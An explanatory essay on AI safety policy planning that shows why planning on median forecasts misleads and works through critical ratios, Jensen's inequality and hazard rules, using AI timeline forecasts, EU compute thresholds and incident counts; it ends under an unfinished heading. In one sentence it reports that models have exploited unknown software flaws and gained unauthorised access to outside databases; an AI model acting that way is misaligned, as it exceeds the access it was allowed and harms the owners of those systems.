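# Planning AI safety policy around median forecasts: why it goes wrong and how to plan with the whole range

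## What a median forecast says and how AI policy uses it

A median forecast is the value that a forecaster thinks an uncertain quantity is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. If a researcher's median year for some AI capability is 2035, she thinks there is an even chance that it will arrive by then. AI safety policy includes both the laws that governments apply to powerful AI models and the precautions that developers take to keep those models from causing serious harm. Median forecasts matter a great deal in this field because most decisions take effect long after someone makes them. An agency hires inspectors for models that no company has built yet, and a company starts on protections against an ability that its models still lack. Both need a forecast, and it tends to be a single number.

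### The median, the mean and the percentiles

A median forecast summarizes a forecast distribution, which is the full set of values the quantity might take, with a probability for each. Suppose a regulator asks an analyst how many serious AI incidents companies will report next year, and she lists ten outcomes that she considers equally likely: 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 30 and 120. Her median is 7, halfway between the fifth and sixth outcomes. The mean, also called the expected value, is the average of all outcomes, weighted by their probability. Her ten numbers add up to 200, so her mean is 20, which is nearly three times the median and higher than eight of her ten outcomes.

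A percentile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. The median is the 50th percentile, and the quantity has a 10% chance of exceeding the 90th percentile. In the analyst's list, any number between 30 and 120 could be the 90th percentile. A common convention is to use the midpoint, 75.

So she could truthfully answer 7, 20 or 75, depending on what the regulator meant. The answers differ so much because her distribution is skewed, since the count can't be less than zero but can be very high. Many AI forecasts are skewed for the same reason. In a symmetric distribution, the median and the mean are equal.

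### What planners forecast, and what hangs on it

The best-known AI forecasts give dates, usually for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, trace how these forecasts have changed. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2060. In a similar survey a year later, it was 2047. Some forecasters now expect much earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35–65%. Part of the spread comes from differing definitions. The date matters to policy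 because it determines when to start work on slow safeguards. Each safeguard has a lead time, the interval between starting work on it and having it work, so a planner who wants it ready when AGI arrives has to count back from an unknown date.

Planners also forecast how much computation AI developers will use and how many models will use a great deal of it. Training a model means repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the floating point operation (FLOP), one calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip that performs 312 trillion operations per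 second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week, or 5,300 running for ten weeks.

The European Union's AI Act uses the figure of 10^25 as a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds as a first filter because a company can estimate training compute before it trains the model, outsiders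 such as cloud providers can check the figure, and cutting compute to stay below the threshold generally makes the model less capable. They also call compute a crude proxy for danger and would not use it to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Regulators need a forecast of how many models the filter will catch. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306, which leaves a 5% chance on each side. The count affects where regulators set the threshold, whether they move it, and how many staff they need. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The EU's AI Office, which enforces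 these rules, has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

Incidents are the third thing to forecast, both their number and their severity. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) predicts that they will become more frequent and more consequential as AI improves, and points to models that have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois that cover incident reporting for the most powerful models. New York gives developers 72 hours to report, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Agencies have to read those reports and act on them, so the forecast affects how many investigators they employ and how much spare capacity they keep for a bad month.

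Developers face a version of the date problem in their own rules. Several have published safety frameworks, which commit them to tighter security or tighter limits on release once a model reaches a capability threshold. The threshold is a level of dangerous ability that the company states in advance, such as being able to help design a pathogen or carry out AI research unaided, and the company tests new models for it. Sarma and colleagues list OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a counterpart in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which providers write Safety and Security Frameworks that state who oversees, owns, monitors and checks the risk.

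A test result triggers a capability threshold, but planning for the threshold still requires a forecast because the safeguard has to exist when the test comes back positive. If the safeguard takes two years to build, someone has to estimate the date of that result two years in advance.

### Why forecasters report medians

Part of the median's appeal is that it is easy to state and to roughly understand. "Even odds by 2047" fits in a headline. Medians also make it easy to see how far a forecast has moved and in which direction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, reported that one forecaster's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) uses medians to plot the views of fifteen forecasters on one chart, each as an icon at the median with a rough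 interval around it.

The stronger reason is that outliers barely affect the median. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. One question was how many years it would take until there was a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 70 years, and the mean was about 784,000 years. The 15th percentile was 20 years and the 85th was 200, but answers have no upper limit, and a few enormous ones raised the mean. The invented incident list shows the same effect. If its largest entry changes from 120 to 1,020, the mean rises from 20 to 110 while the median stays at 7.

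Another problem with using the mean for dates is that it may not exist. If a forecaster gives an event even a small chance of never happening, her forecast has no finite mean date. It still has a median if she thinks the event is more likely than not to happen eventually.

The median also stays the same whether a forecaster works with amounts or with their exponents. Suppose the largest training run of some future year is equally likely to use 10^25, 10^26 or 10^28 FLOP. The median is 10^26 FLOP on either scale. The mean is about 3.4 × 10^27 if she averages the amounts and about 2 × 10^26 if she averages the exponents, a sixteenfold difference that comes only from the choice of scale. Adamczewski notes that the median is convenient for combining a panel's forecasts, because it gives the same result whether one takes it across the experts' probabilities for a given year or across their years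 for a given probability.

All this makes the median a good one-number summary of a panel, but it can leave out a lot. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, with AGI defined as affordable AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a headline median of 2050. That figure assumes that the event happens before 2100, to which the median expert gave 80%. If one person held both views, they would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Also assuming the event happens before 2100, the panel gave 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, so the combined chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

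Adamczewski combines the experts' forecasts by taking medians, but he urges people not to reduce the survey to a single median year. His short version gives a 20% chance that machines could do all human tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103.

### A summary of belief and an input to a plan

Critics of median planning object that a ministry or company takes the median year, or the median count, builds the programme that would be right if that value came true, and ignores the rest of the range. Sarma and colleagues rate specific timeline predictions as a weak signal, because they have no track record and change a lot with their assumptions, while they rate trends in compute as a strong one. They advise treating forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around", meaning that officials should ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures, including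 early and awkward ones, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. A single year is also easily misread. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord writes that most people hear it as the moment they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

The complaint can confuse two separate questions. The first is whether the median is a good summary of what forecasters believe. It is usually about as good as one number can be, but it does badly when opinion splits into camps. Adamczewski found such a split in the researchers' views on the automation of all occupations. For both 2080 and 2100, one large cluster put the probability near zero and another put it near one. The median of two such camps can be a view that hardly anyone holds, or it can move from one camp's view to the other's when a few people change their minds.

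The second question is whether the median is a good number to put into a plan. The answer depends on things the forecast doesn't contain, mainly the harm from falling short, the harm from overshooting, and how easily the planner can correct course later. Suppose a developer's median date for a dangerous capability is the start of 2030, and the safeguard takes exactly three years to build. Starting at the beginning of 2027 gives a 50% chance of being late. If being late means holding a finished model back for a few months, the company may reasonably accept that chance. If it means that customers are already using the model when the capability appears, the company should probably start earlier, even though its forecast is the same.

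The regulator with the ten outcomes is in the same position. Staff who can handle 7 incidents a year will be overrun in half of the outcomes, by one incident in the mildest of these and by 113 in the worst. If the agency can borrow people from elsewhere within days, capacity for 7 may be sensible. If it can't, and each incident added to a backlog does more harm than the last, then the average harm will exceed the harm in a year with the average number of incidents (Jensen's inequality), and that capacity is too small. Planning for the mean doesn't automatically solve the problem, since a team built for 20 would have spare staff in eight outcomes out of ten. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that over-preparing also has drawbacks.

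Keeping the forecast separate from the decision about how to prepare also protects the forecast. Someone who decides to prepare for the 90th percentile has not found an error in the median, and has no reason to ask the forecaster to change it. A forecaster who thinks early preparation is wise may also move her dates earlier to encourage it. Her stated probabilities then partly reflect her view of the consequences, and readers can't easily tell. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast and reasonably act on it differently. They can do so only if the forecaster hasn't adjusted it to favor a particular decision.

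## When the median is the right number to plan on

Choosing a plan requires a forecaster's probabilities and a judgment about how bad each error would be. A loss function expresses that judgment as a number for each plan under each outcome. A planner can then calculate each plan's average loss over the whole forecast distribution and choose the plan with the lowest. That plan sometimes fits the median, but it can also be far from it.

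Writing the rule down is awkward in AI policy because the harm from preparing too late is easier to see than the harm from preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues describe the harm from lateness as vivid and easy to attribute. Companies release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and everyone can see that nobody had prepared. The harm from preparing too early is diffuse and slow to appear. Compliance burdens start-ups more than large incumbents, clumsy rules can cripple defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. Sarma and colleagues add that a planner who merely points to this asymmetry can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. A loss function puts a number on the asymmetry, which other people can dispute.

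### One forecast, three loss functions

The regulator has to choose how many incidents a year her staff can handle. Her forecast has ten equally likely counts (2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 30 and 120), with a median of 7 and a mean of 20.

Suppose that each incident beyond capacity adds one point of loss, and so does each unused unit of capacity. At a capacity of 7, five outcomes exceed the plan and five don't. Adding room for one more incident would remove a point of loss in half of the outcomes and add one in the other half, so she gains nothing by it. Beyond 8, more outcomes lie below the plan than above it, and each further increase adds more loss than it removes. The median therefore gives the lowest average loss, and replacing the 120 with a 9 would not change the median.

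If the cost instead grows with the square of the miss, missing by ten costs a hundred times as much as missing by one. Each outcome then affects the choice of capacity in proportion to its distance, and the best capacity is the mean, where the total distance to the outcomes below equals the total distance to the outcomes above. Here the mean is 20. The distances from 20 to the eight outcomes below it add up to 110 incidents, as do the distances to the two outcomes above it.

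A third loss function assigns nine units of loss to each incident beyond capacity and still assigns one to each idle unit of capacity. The table gives the average loss of three plans under each loss function.

| Capacity | Equal cost per unit | Squared miss | Falling short costs nine times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (median) | 16 | 1,339 | 132 |
| 20 (mean) | 22 | 1,170 | 110 |
| 30 | 28 | 1,270 | 100 |

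Each column has its lowest loss in a different row, even though the forecast is the same. Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) gives the general result. For any forecast distribution with a finite spread, the median minimises the average absolute error, the mean minimises the average squared error, and some other percentile minimises the average loss when a unit of error counts for more in one direction than in the other.

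Gneiting also ran a simulation that shows how judging a forecast of the mean by absolute error can mislead. Forecasters predicted the daily price of a volatile asset 100,000 times. One knew the process behind the prices and always gave the true mean. Another gave 0.05 every day. The first had the lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. But the second had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the prices were so skewed that each day's median was only 0.455 of its mean. A forecaster who knew the process and gave the median would have had an average absolute error of 0.86.

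Percentage error, which around half of the businesses in several surveys used, was an even worse measure because the best score went to whoever guessed closest to zero. An agency that grades its forecasters this way will teach them to guess low. Gneiting advises anyone who asks for a single number to say beforehand either how they will score it or which summary they want, such as the mean or the median.

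### Unequal costs and the critical ratio

The last column of the table follows a rule that a planner can work out without trying every capacity. Let u be the cost of each unit of shortfall and o the cost of each unit of overshoot, and imagine raising the plan by one small unit. If the quantity turns out to exceed the plan, the extra unit saves u. If it doesn't, the extra unit wastes o. Raising the plan pays as long as

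u × P(quantity exceeds the plan) > o × P(quantity falls below the plan).

The best plan is the point where the two sides are equal. At that point, the probability that the quantity falls below the plan is u / (u + o). This fraction, called the critical ratio, gives the percentile to plan for. If a unit of shortfall is nine times as bad as a unit of excess, the ratio is 9/10 and the planner should prepare for the 90th percentile. If the two are equally bad, the ratio is 1/2 and she should prepare for the median. If a unit of excess is three times as bad as a unit of shortfall, the ratio is 1/4 and she should prepare for the 25th percentile, which in the regulator's case is a capacity of 4.

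The planner needs only a rough idea of how much worse a missed incident is than an idle investigator. With the ten outcomes above, a capacity of 30 is the right plan if a missed incident is between four and nine times as bad, so officials who disagree about whether it is five or eight times as bad would still choose the same capacity. Planning for 7 is right only if they think the two are about equally bad.

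For an arrival date the direction is reversed, because the dangerous error is to plan for a date that is too late. Postponing readiness by a year adds a loss of u if the event has already happened and avoids a loss of o if it hasn't. The best date is therefore the one with a probability of o / (u + o) that the event comes first. If a year of lateness is nine times as bad as a year of earliness, that is the 10th percentile. In the Forethought essay, Toby Ord gives his own forecast for transformative AI, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to a hundred years after he wrote it in 2026. A planner who shares his forecast and thinks lateness is nine times as bad should be ready by about 2029. One who thinks the two are equally bad can aim for the median, 2038. If earliness were nine times as bad, the target would be the 90th percentile, about a century away, so she would not start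 preparing yet.

The rule also works in reverse, so choosing a percentile to plan on implies a judgement about how much worse it is to be late than early. *Implication of AI timelines on planning and solutions*, a forum post about AI safety research, imagines a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2036 and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2051, and argues against planning to solve the safety problem by around the 50% date. Someone who aims for 2036 is acting as if being a year late were nine times as bad as being a year early, while someone who aims for 2051 is acting as if the two were equally bad, which few people in AI safety would openly claim. Aiming for the 1% date implies a ratio of 99 to one, and a planner who proposes it should be able to defend that ratio.

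Using the critical ratio means assuming that the hundredth unit of shortfall is as bad as the first, which is often roughly true for staff or equipment but often false for harm.

### The flaw of averages

Planning on a single number can also mislead a planner about what her plan will cost. Sam Savage, who teaches managers about uncertainty, gives an example in *The DNA of Supply Chains*, a chapter of one of his books. A drug firm stocks five units of a perishable antibiotic each month because demand averages five. Each unsold unit spoils at a loss of $50, and each missing unit costs $150 in air freight. The cost is zero only when demand is exactly five, so the average cost is above zero if demand varies at all. Yet when Savage falsely tells his classes that the average cost must be zero, nearly all of the students nod.

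Suppose demand is equally likely to be three, five or seven. These outcomes cost $100, nothing and $300, so the average cost is $133. Demand above five doesn't make up for demand below it, because a miss in either direction costs money.

Savage (2002), in *The Flaw of Averages*, named this mistake and illustrated it with a statistician who drowns while fording a river that is three feet deep on average. The mathematics behind it is a much older result, Jensen's inequality. If a cost is convex, the average cost is at least the cost of the average outcome. A convex cost has a graph that bends upwards, so the cost rises faster as the quantity grows. The V-shaped antibiotic costs are convex too.

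The proof takes only a few lines. Draw the straight line that touches the cost curve at the mean outcome. (At the point of a V, any line that passes through the point and stays below both arms will do.) A convex curve never dips below such a line, so in every outcome the true cost is at least the height of the line. The same must hold for the averages. But the average height of a straight line is its height at the mean, because outcomes above and below the mean cancel out, and at the mean the line touches the curve. In symbols, if μ is the mean and b the slope of the line,

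f(x) ≥ f(μ) + b(x − μ) for every x, and so E[f(X)] ≥ f(μ),

where E stands for the average over all outcomes. If the curve is concave, which means that it bends downwards, it never rises above the line and the inequality reverses. If the cost is a straight line, the two sides are equal and averages do no harm.

Savage gives a concave example too, in a newspaper article also called *The Flaw of Averages*. A manager at a chip company expects annual demand of between 50,000 and 150,000 chips. His boss insists on one number, is given 100,000, plans a factory of that size, and calculates a profit of $10 million on a spreadsheet. But the factory can't sell more than it makes. If demand is evenly spread over the range, average sales are 87,500, and the company earns the $10 million only in years when demand reaches 100,000.

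Few people seem to keep this principle in mind. Savage (2026) reports in *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta* that most of the mathematicians and statisticians he asks about Jensen's inequality have heard of it but can't tell him what it means.

### A wrong estimate and a wrong decision

The antibiotic firm makes two mistakes that need separate fixes. It budgets nothing for spoilage and freight, which will cost it $133 a month on average. It also stocks the wrong amount. The critical ratio is 150/200, or 0.75, so the firm should stock for the 75th percentile of demand. In the three-outcome version that means seven units, which lowers the average cost to $100 a month. If the firm corrected only its budget, it would expect the right average cost but still pay $33 a month more than necessary.

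A planner can get the budget wrong and still make the right decision. Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957 found an important class of problems in which this always happens. Theil's paper, *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, considers a policy maker who acts over several periods and learns as she goes. It shows that, under certain conditions, her best first action is the one she would choose if every uncertain quantity were sure to equal its mean. Economists call this property certainty equivalence.

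Two main conditions must hold. Costs must be quadratic, meaning they grow with the square of the misses and of the actions. The system must also be linear, so that next year's situation is a weighted sum of this year's situation, the action and a random shock. Hansen and Sargent explain in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* that a planner can then solve the problem as if she knew the future, and afterward replace the unknown values with her best forecasts. They also show that a similar separation holds when she distrusts her own model of the system. Her distrust changes how she forecasts but doesn't change the first step.

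QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, an online economics lecture, tests the property on a computer. The decision maker tries to hold one quantity near zero while random shocks push it around, and the lecture varies the size of the shocks from zero to large. Her best response is always to correct the same fraction of the gap, however large the shocks are. But the expected loss from the shocks grows with the square of their size, so shocks three times as large add nine times as much loss. In a problem like this, a planner can ignore the uncertainty when she chooses what to do, but she needs to account for it when she requests money to cover the losses.

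The regulator with squared costs is in this position. She should choose a capacity of 20 whether she treats 20 as certain or averages over all ten outcomes. Her expected loss would be zero if 20 were certain, but it is 1,170 over the ten outcomes.

Certainty equivalence is a result about the mean, although people sometimes talk as if it also justified planning on the median. It justifies that only when the two are equal, and in skewed forecasts, which are common in AI, they differ.

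### What happens to a median inside a cost function

Jensen's inequality also concerns the mean, but Richard de Neufville of MIT, in a recorded lecture on project design, extends the warning to any single forecast, including the most likely value and the median. He says none of them gives the right average when a planner puts it through a calculation. He is right to warn planners, but the median has one advantage over the mean. If a cost always rises with the quantity, the cost at the median quantity is the median cost, because larger quantities cost more and smaller ones cost less. An official who puts the median number of incidents into such a cost formula gets a figure that the true cost is as likely to exceed as not.

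A planner usually wants the average, though. Budgets that cover many years or agencies depend on averages because the same money has to cover both good and bad years. Comparing a safeguard's price with the harm it prevents also requires the average. The gap between the median cost and the average cost depends on how skewed the forecast is and how sharply the cost curve bends.

A lognormal distribution illustrates the size of the gap. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, and the distribution suits many positive quantities that could be several times higher or lower than expected. It has two parameters, the median m and the log-spread s, which is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. With s = 0.8, the forecaster is 90% sure that the quantity will lie between about a quarter of the median and 3.7 times the median.

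Now let the cost grow as the quantity to the power k. The quantity can be written as X = m × exp(sZ), where Z is a standard bell-curve variable, so X^k = m^k × exp(ksZ). The average of exp(tZ) is exp(t²/2) for any number t, which gives

E[X^k] = m^k × exp(k²s²/2).

The factor on the right is the number by which the average harm exceeds the harm at the median. With s = 0.8, the factor is 1.38 when harm is proportional to the quantity (k = 1), 3.6 when it grows with the square, and 17.8 when it grows with the cube. If harm grows with the cube of the number of incidents, a planner who estimates average harm from her median forecast will be too low by a factor of nearly 18.

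Planning on the mean instead of the median corrects only part of the error in expected cost. The mean is 1.38 times the median. If costs grow with the square of the outcome, using the mean corrects a factor of 1.9 and leaves another factor of 1.9, which comes from the curvature. If costs grow with the cube, it corrects a factor of 2.6 and misses a further 6.8. The more steeply costs rise, the less a better single number helps. The gaps are larger still for heavy-tailed quantities, in which rare, very large outcomes make up much of the total. Where costs follow no simple formula, a computer can draw thousands of outcomes from the forecast and average their costs.

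When the cost is mildly concave, planning on the median underestimates the average cost and planning on the mean overestimates it. For example, if the cost grows with the square root of the quantity and s is still 0.8, the average cost is 8% above the cost at the median and 8% below the cost at the mean.

When harm has an upper limit, planning on the median can be too pessimistic. Suppose that harm grows by one unit with each incident up to the seventh, when the company withdraws the product and no further harm occurs. The regulator's median of 7 incidents gives seven units of harm. The average harm over her ten outcomes is only 5.5 units, because the five low outcomes bring the average down and the five high ones count as only seven units each.

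### Harm that starts at a threshold

Some harms begin only when a quantity passes a limit. In 1997 the US Weather Service forecast that the Red River in North Dakota would crest at 49 feet, and officials in Grand Forks planned around that figure. The river rose above 50 feet and breached the dikes. The flood did $2 billion of damage and drove 50,000 people from their homes, according to Savage, who uses it as an example of the flaw of averages. The forecast was off by a modest amount, but the damage was so large because almost all of it began just past the limit.

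Suppose harm H occurs whenever a quantity X exceeds a level c, and no harm occurs otherwise. The expected harm is H × P(X > c). A planner who relies on the median would instead estimate the harm as H if the median is above c and zero if it isn't.

Suppose that the regulator's reporting system breaks down if it receives more than 25 incidents in a year, at a cost of $50 million. Two of her ten outcomes exceed 25, so the expected harm is $10 million. Planning on the median of 7 incidents would put the harm at zero. Planning on the mean of 20 would too, so switching from medians to means does not fix this kind of problem. If the system instead breaks down above 5 incidents, planning on the median would put the harm at $50 million, but the chance of a breakdown is only 60% and the expected harm is $30 million. The median can therefore lead her to underestimate or overestimate the expected harm.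 The error is never more than half the cost of a breakdown, because the probability of exceeding a level above the median is at most 50% and the probability of exceeding a level below it is at least 50%.

An error of that size can still reverse a decision. Weather forecasters have used the cost-loss model to deal with this problem since the 1950s. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L. Not taking it costs L × P on average, where P is the probability of the event, so the precaution is worth taking whenever P is greater than C/L. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth taking whenever the chance of the event exceeds 10%. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather forecasting system, concentrates on C/L ratios between 0.01 and 0.2 when assessing forecasts of severe weather, on the grounds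 that these are more typical in practice.

The cost-loss model and the critical ratio give the same rule. According to *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015), which links the two, a user whose cost-loss ratio is 0.1 should act when the 90th percentile of the forecast crosses the danger level. Someone who plans on the median acts only when the median crosses that level, which means waiting until the probability of danger reaches 50%. That is the best policy only for a precaution that costs half as much as the loss it prevents. If the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, the median planner ignores every warning between 10% and 50%. If it costs 80% of the loss, she takes it at probabilities between 50% and 80%, when going without it would cost less on average.

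In Ord's essay, a mayor hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider that credible. By the cost-loss rule, the mayor should take every precaution that costs less than a fifth of the loss it would prevent. Few precautions prevent the whole loss, though. If evacuation plans cost a tenth of the damage but would avert only half of it, C/L is 0.2 rather than 0.1, and the plans would only break even.

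### When being late at all is the loss

The critical ratio works for an arrival date if each extra year of lateness does about the same extra damage. Some safeguards don't meet this condition. If a company lacks adequate security when its model becomes worth stealing, and a thief copies the model, the loss happens all at once, so the company gains little from finishing the security work a month late rather than a year late.

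Let K be this lump loss and e the cost of each year the safeguard is ready before it is needed. The right date depends on the hazard, which is the chance that the event arrives in the next year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. Waiting another year saves e but risks K with a probability equal to the hazard. A planner should therefore wait while hazard × K is less than e, and be ready when the hazard rises to e/K.

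The same result follows from the full expected cost. Let F(t) be the probability that the event comes before date t, and f(t) the probability density at t. The expected cost of being ready at t is K × F(t), plus e for each expected year between t and the arrival. Moving t slightly later adds K × f(t) and saves e × (1 − F(t)) per unit of delay. These balance when the hazard, f(t) / (1 − F(t)), equals e/K.

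Suppose being late costs twelve times as much as a year of upkeep on a safeguard that is ready early, so e/K is about 8.3%. Suppose also that the hazard is 2% in 2027 and rises by two percentage points a year. It first exceeds e/K in 2031, when it rises from 8% to 10%, so the safeguard should be ready at the start of that year. By then, there is a 19% chance that the capability has already arrived. The median arrival date falls in 2034. Aiming for the start of 2034 instead saves 2.2 years of upkeep on average, but it raises the chance of being late from 19% to 45%, and the extra 26 points cost as much as 3.1 years of upkeep.

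The hazard rule can't be turned into a fixed percentile, because the percentile would change with the shape of the forecast. If the hazard is a constant 5% a year, the median arrival is 13 to 14 years away, but that doesn't affect the decision. A planner with e/K below 5% should be ready at once, and one with e/K above 5% should not build the safeguard until something raises the hazard.

Many real forecasts are messier, with a hazard that rises and then falls. Ord breaks down a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario, into American presidential terms. It gave a 28% chance that AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive in the rest of the current term, 35% in the next one, 13% in the one after, and 24% later than that. The chance for each term, given that nothing had happened before it, is 28%, then 49%, then 35%. Suppose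 a safeguard costs 40% of K to maintain for a term. On this forecast it should be ready when the next term begins. If that term passes without the event, the upkeep costs more than the protection is worth, and the planner should consider standing the safeguard down, as long as she can rebuild it quickly. She couldn't make that second decision from a single date, whether the median or any other.

Computer engineers use a similar rule. *Optimizing Waiting Thresholds Within A State Machine* (2018) analyzes how long software managing a fleet of servers should wait for an unresponsive machine to recover on its own before rebooting it. Here the event is welcome, so the advice is reversed. The software should wait while recovery is likely and reboot when the hazard of recovery has fallen to one divided by the time a reboot takes.

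Many safeguards carry both kinds of cost, a lump for being late at all and a further charge u for each year of lateness. The two combine simply. The planner should be ready when

K × hazard + u × F/(1 − F) = e,

where F is the chance that the event has already come and F/(1 − F) is the odds of it. Without the lump, this reduces to the critical ratio. Without the yearly charge, it is the hazard rule. Adding either charge to the other moves the date earlier.

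### Where planning on the median does no damage

The median is most clearly the right number to plan on when each unit of error does the same harm, whether the plan is too high or too low. It is then the best plan however skewed the forecast is. An agency planning its staffing comes close to this if it can hire contractors at short notice for a premium about equal to the cost of an idle employee.

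The median can also be the right number to plan on when the loss from a miss isn't proportional to its size. Gneiting reports an old result of Clive Granger's that if the loss depends only on the size of the miss and the forecast distribution is symmetric with a single peak, the best plan is the centre of the distribution, where the mean and median coincide. This result is more useful for short-range forecasts than for arrival dates, since almost every published distribution of AI timelines has a long right tail.

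The shape of the costs matters less when the range is narrow. Suppose the log-spread is 0.1 instead of 0.8, so the forecaster is 90% sure of being within about 18% of her median. A cost that grows with the square of the outcome then averages 2% more than its value at the median, and one that grows with the cube averages 5% more. A regulator forecasting next month's incident reports may well be in this position. Thresholds are the exception, because even a narrow range can straddle one, as it did in Grand Forks.

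Sometimes the best decision is the same across the whole range of forecasts, so a planner can use any number in it, including the median. Sarma and colleagues judge that technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, mechanisms for tracking trends, and forums for international coordination are worth having for governments whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by a completely different technical route. A ministry can therefore decide whether to train evaluators without settling on a year, though it might need one to decide how many to train.

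The median can also work for yes-or-no precautions. It leads to the same decision as the cost-loss rule whenever the probability of harm is either above or below both 50% and the precaution's cost divided by the loss (C/L). For example, if the chance of harm is 70% and the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, both methods lead to taking the precaution.

The median is also safe enough to plan on when the planner can correct a mistake quickly and cheaply, because a wrong forecast does harm only until the plan is revised. For example, an agency that can borrow staff within days can base its staffing on the median.

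If none of these conditions clearly holds, the planner can compare the average cost of the median plan with that of the best plan. For the regulator with nine-to-one costs, the averages are 132 and 100 units a year, so planning on the median costs her an extra 32. With three-to-one costs, the best capacity is 12 and the averages are 45 and 42, a difference that may not be worth a long argument.

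## Getting a range from forecasters and testing it

The critical ratio and the hazard rule both require more of the forecast distribution than its median. A planner who thinks being late is nine times as bad as being early needs the 10th percentile of the arrival date, and one who faces a lump loss needs the chance of arrival in each year. Published forecasts often leave out both, so she has to ask forecasters for them and then work out how far to trust the answers.

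### What to ask for

A planner should ask a forecaster for at least the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of one quantity. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is the 80% interval. People who start from a central guess tend to stay close to it, so it helps to ask for the two outer numbers first. If the quantity is a date, the planner should also ask for the chance that the event never happens. A forecaster who puts that chance at 15% can't give a 90th percentile, because they think there is only an 85% chance that the event ever happens.

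*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives forecasts in this form for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. All three forecasters work at the AI Futures Project, the group that produced *AI 2027*, a detailed story from April 2025 of how AI might overtake people within a few years.

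| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Asking for two of these numbers and guessing the third would be a mistake. Counting from mid-August 2026, Kokotajlo's dates are about 5, 15 and 44 months away. Each is roughly three times the one before, which fits a lognormal distribution. Lifland's are about 10, 41 and 530 months away. Assuming a lognormal from his first two dates would put his 90th percentile around 2040, thirty years before the date he gave.

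The planner also has to define the event being forecast. Sarma and colleagues compare two questions from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Even when the definition stays the same, how a question is framed can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

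Forecasters predicting the same event can also make different assumptions about the world. The AI Futures Project found that some of its forecasters had been assuming that no government would slow AI down, although the project's documentation implied that they had allowed for it. Since August, all of its forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a ministry that uses them has to adjust for a possible slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival by 2030 without a slowdown, and the ministry thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown, which would cut the chance of arrival by 2030 to 20%. The ministry's figure is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%.

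### Pooling whole distributions

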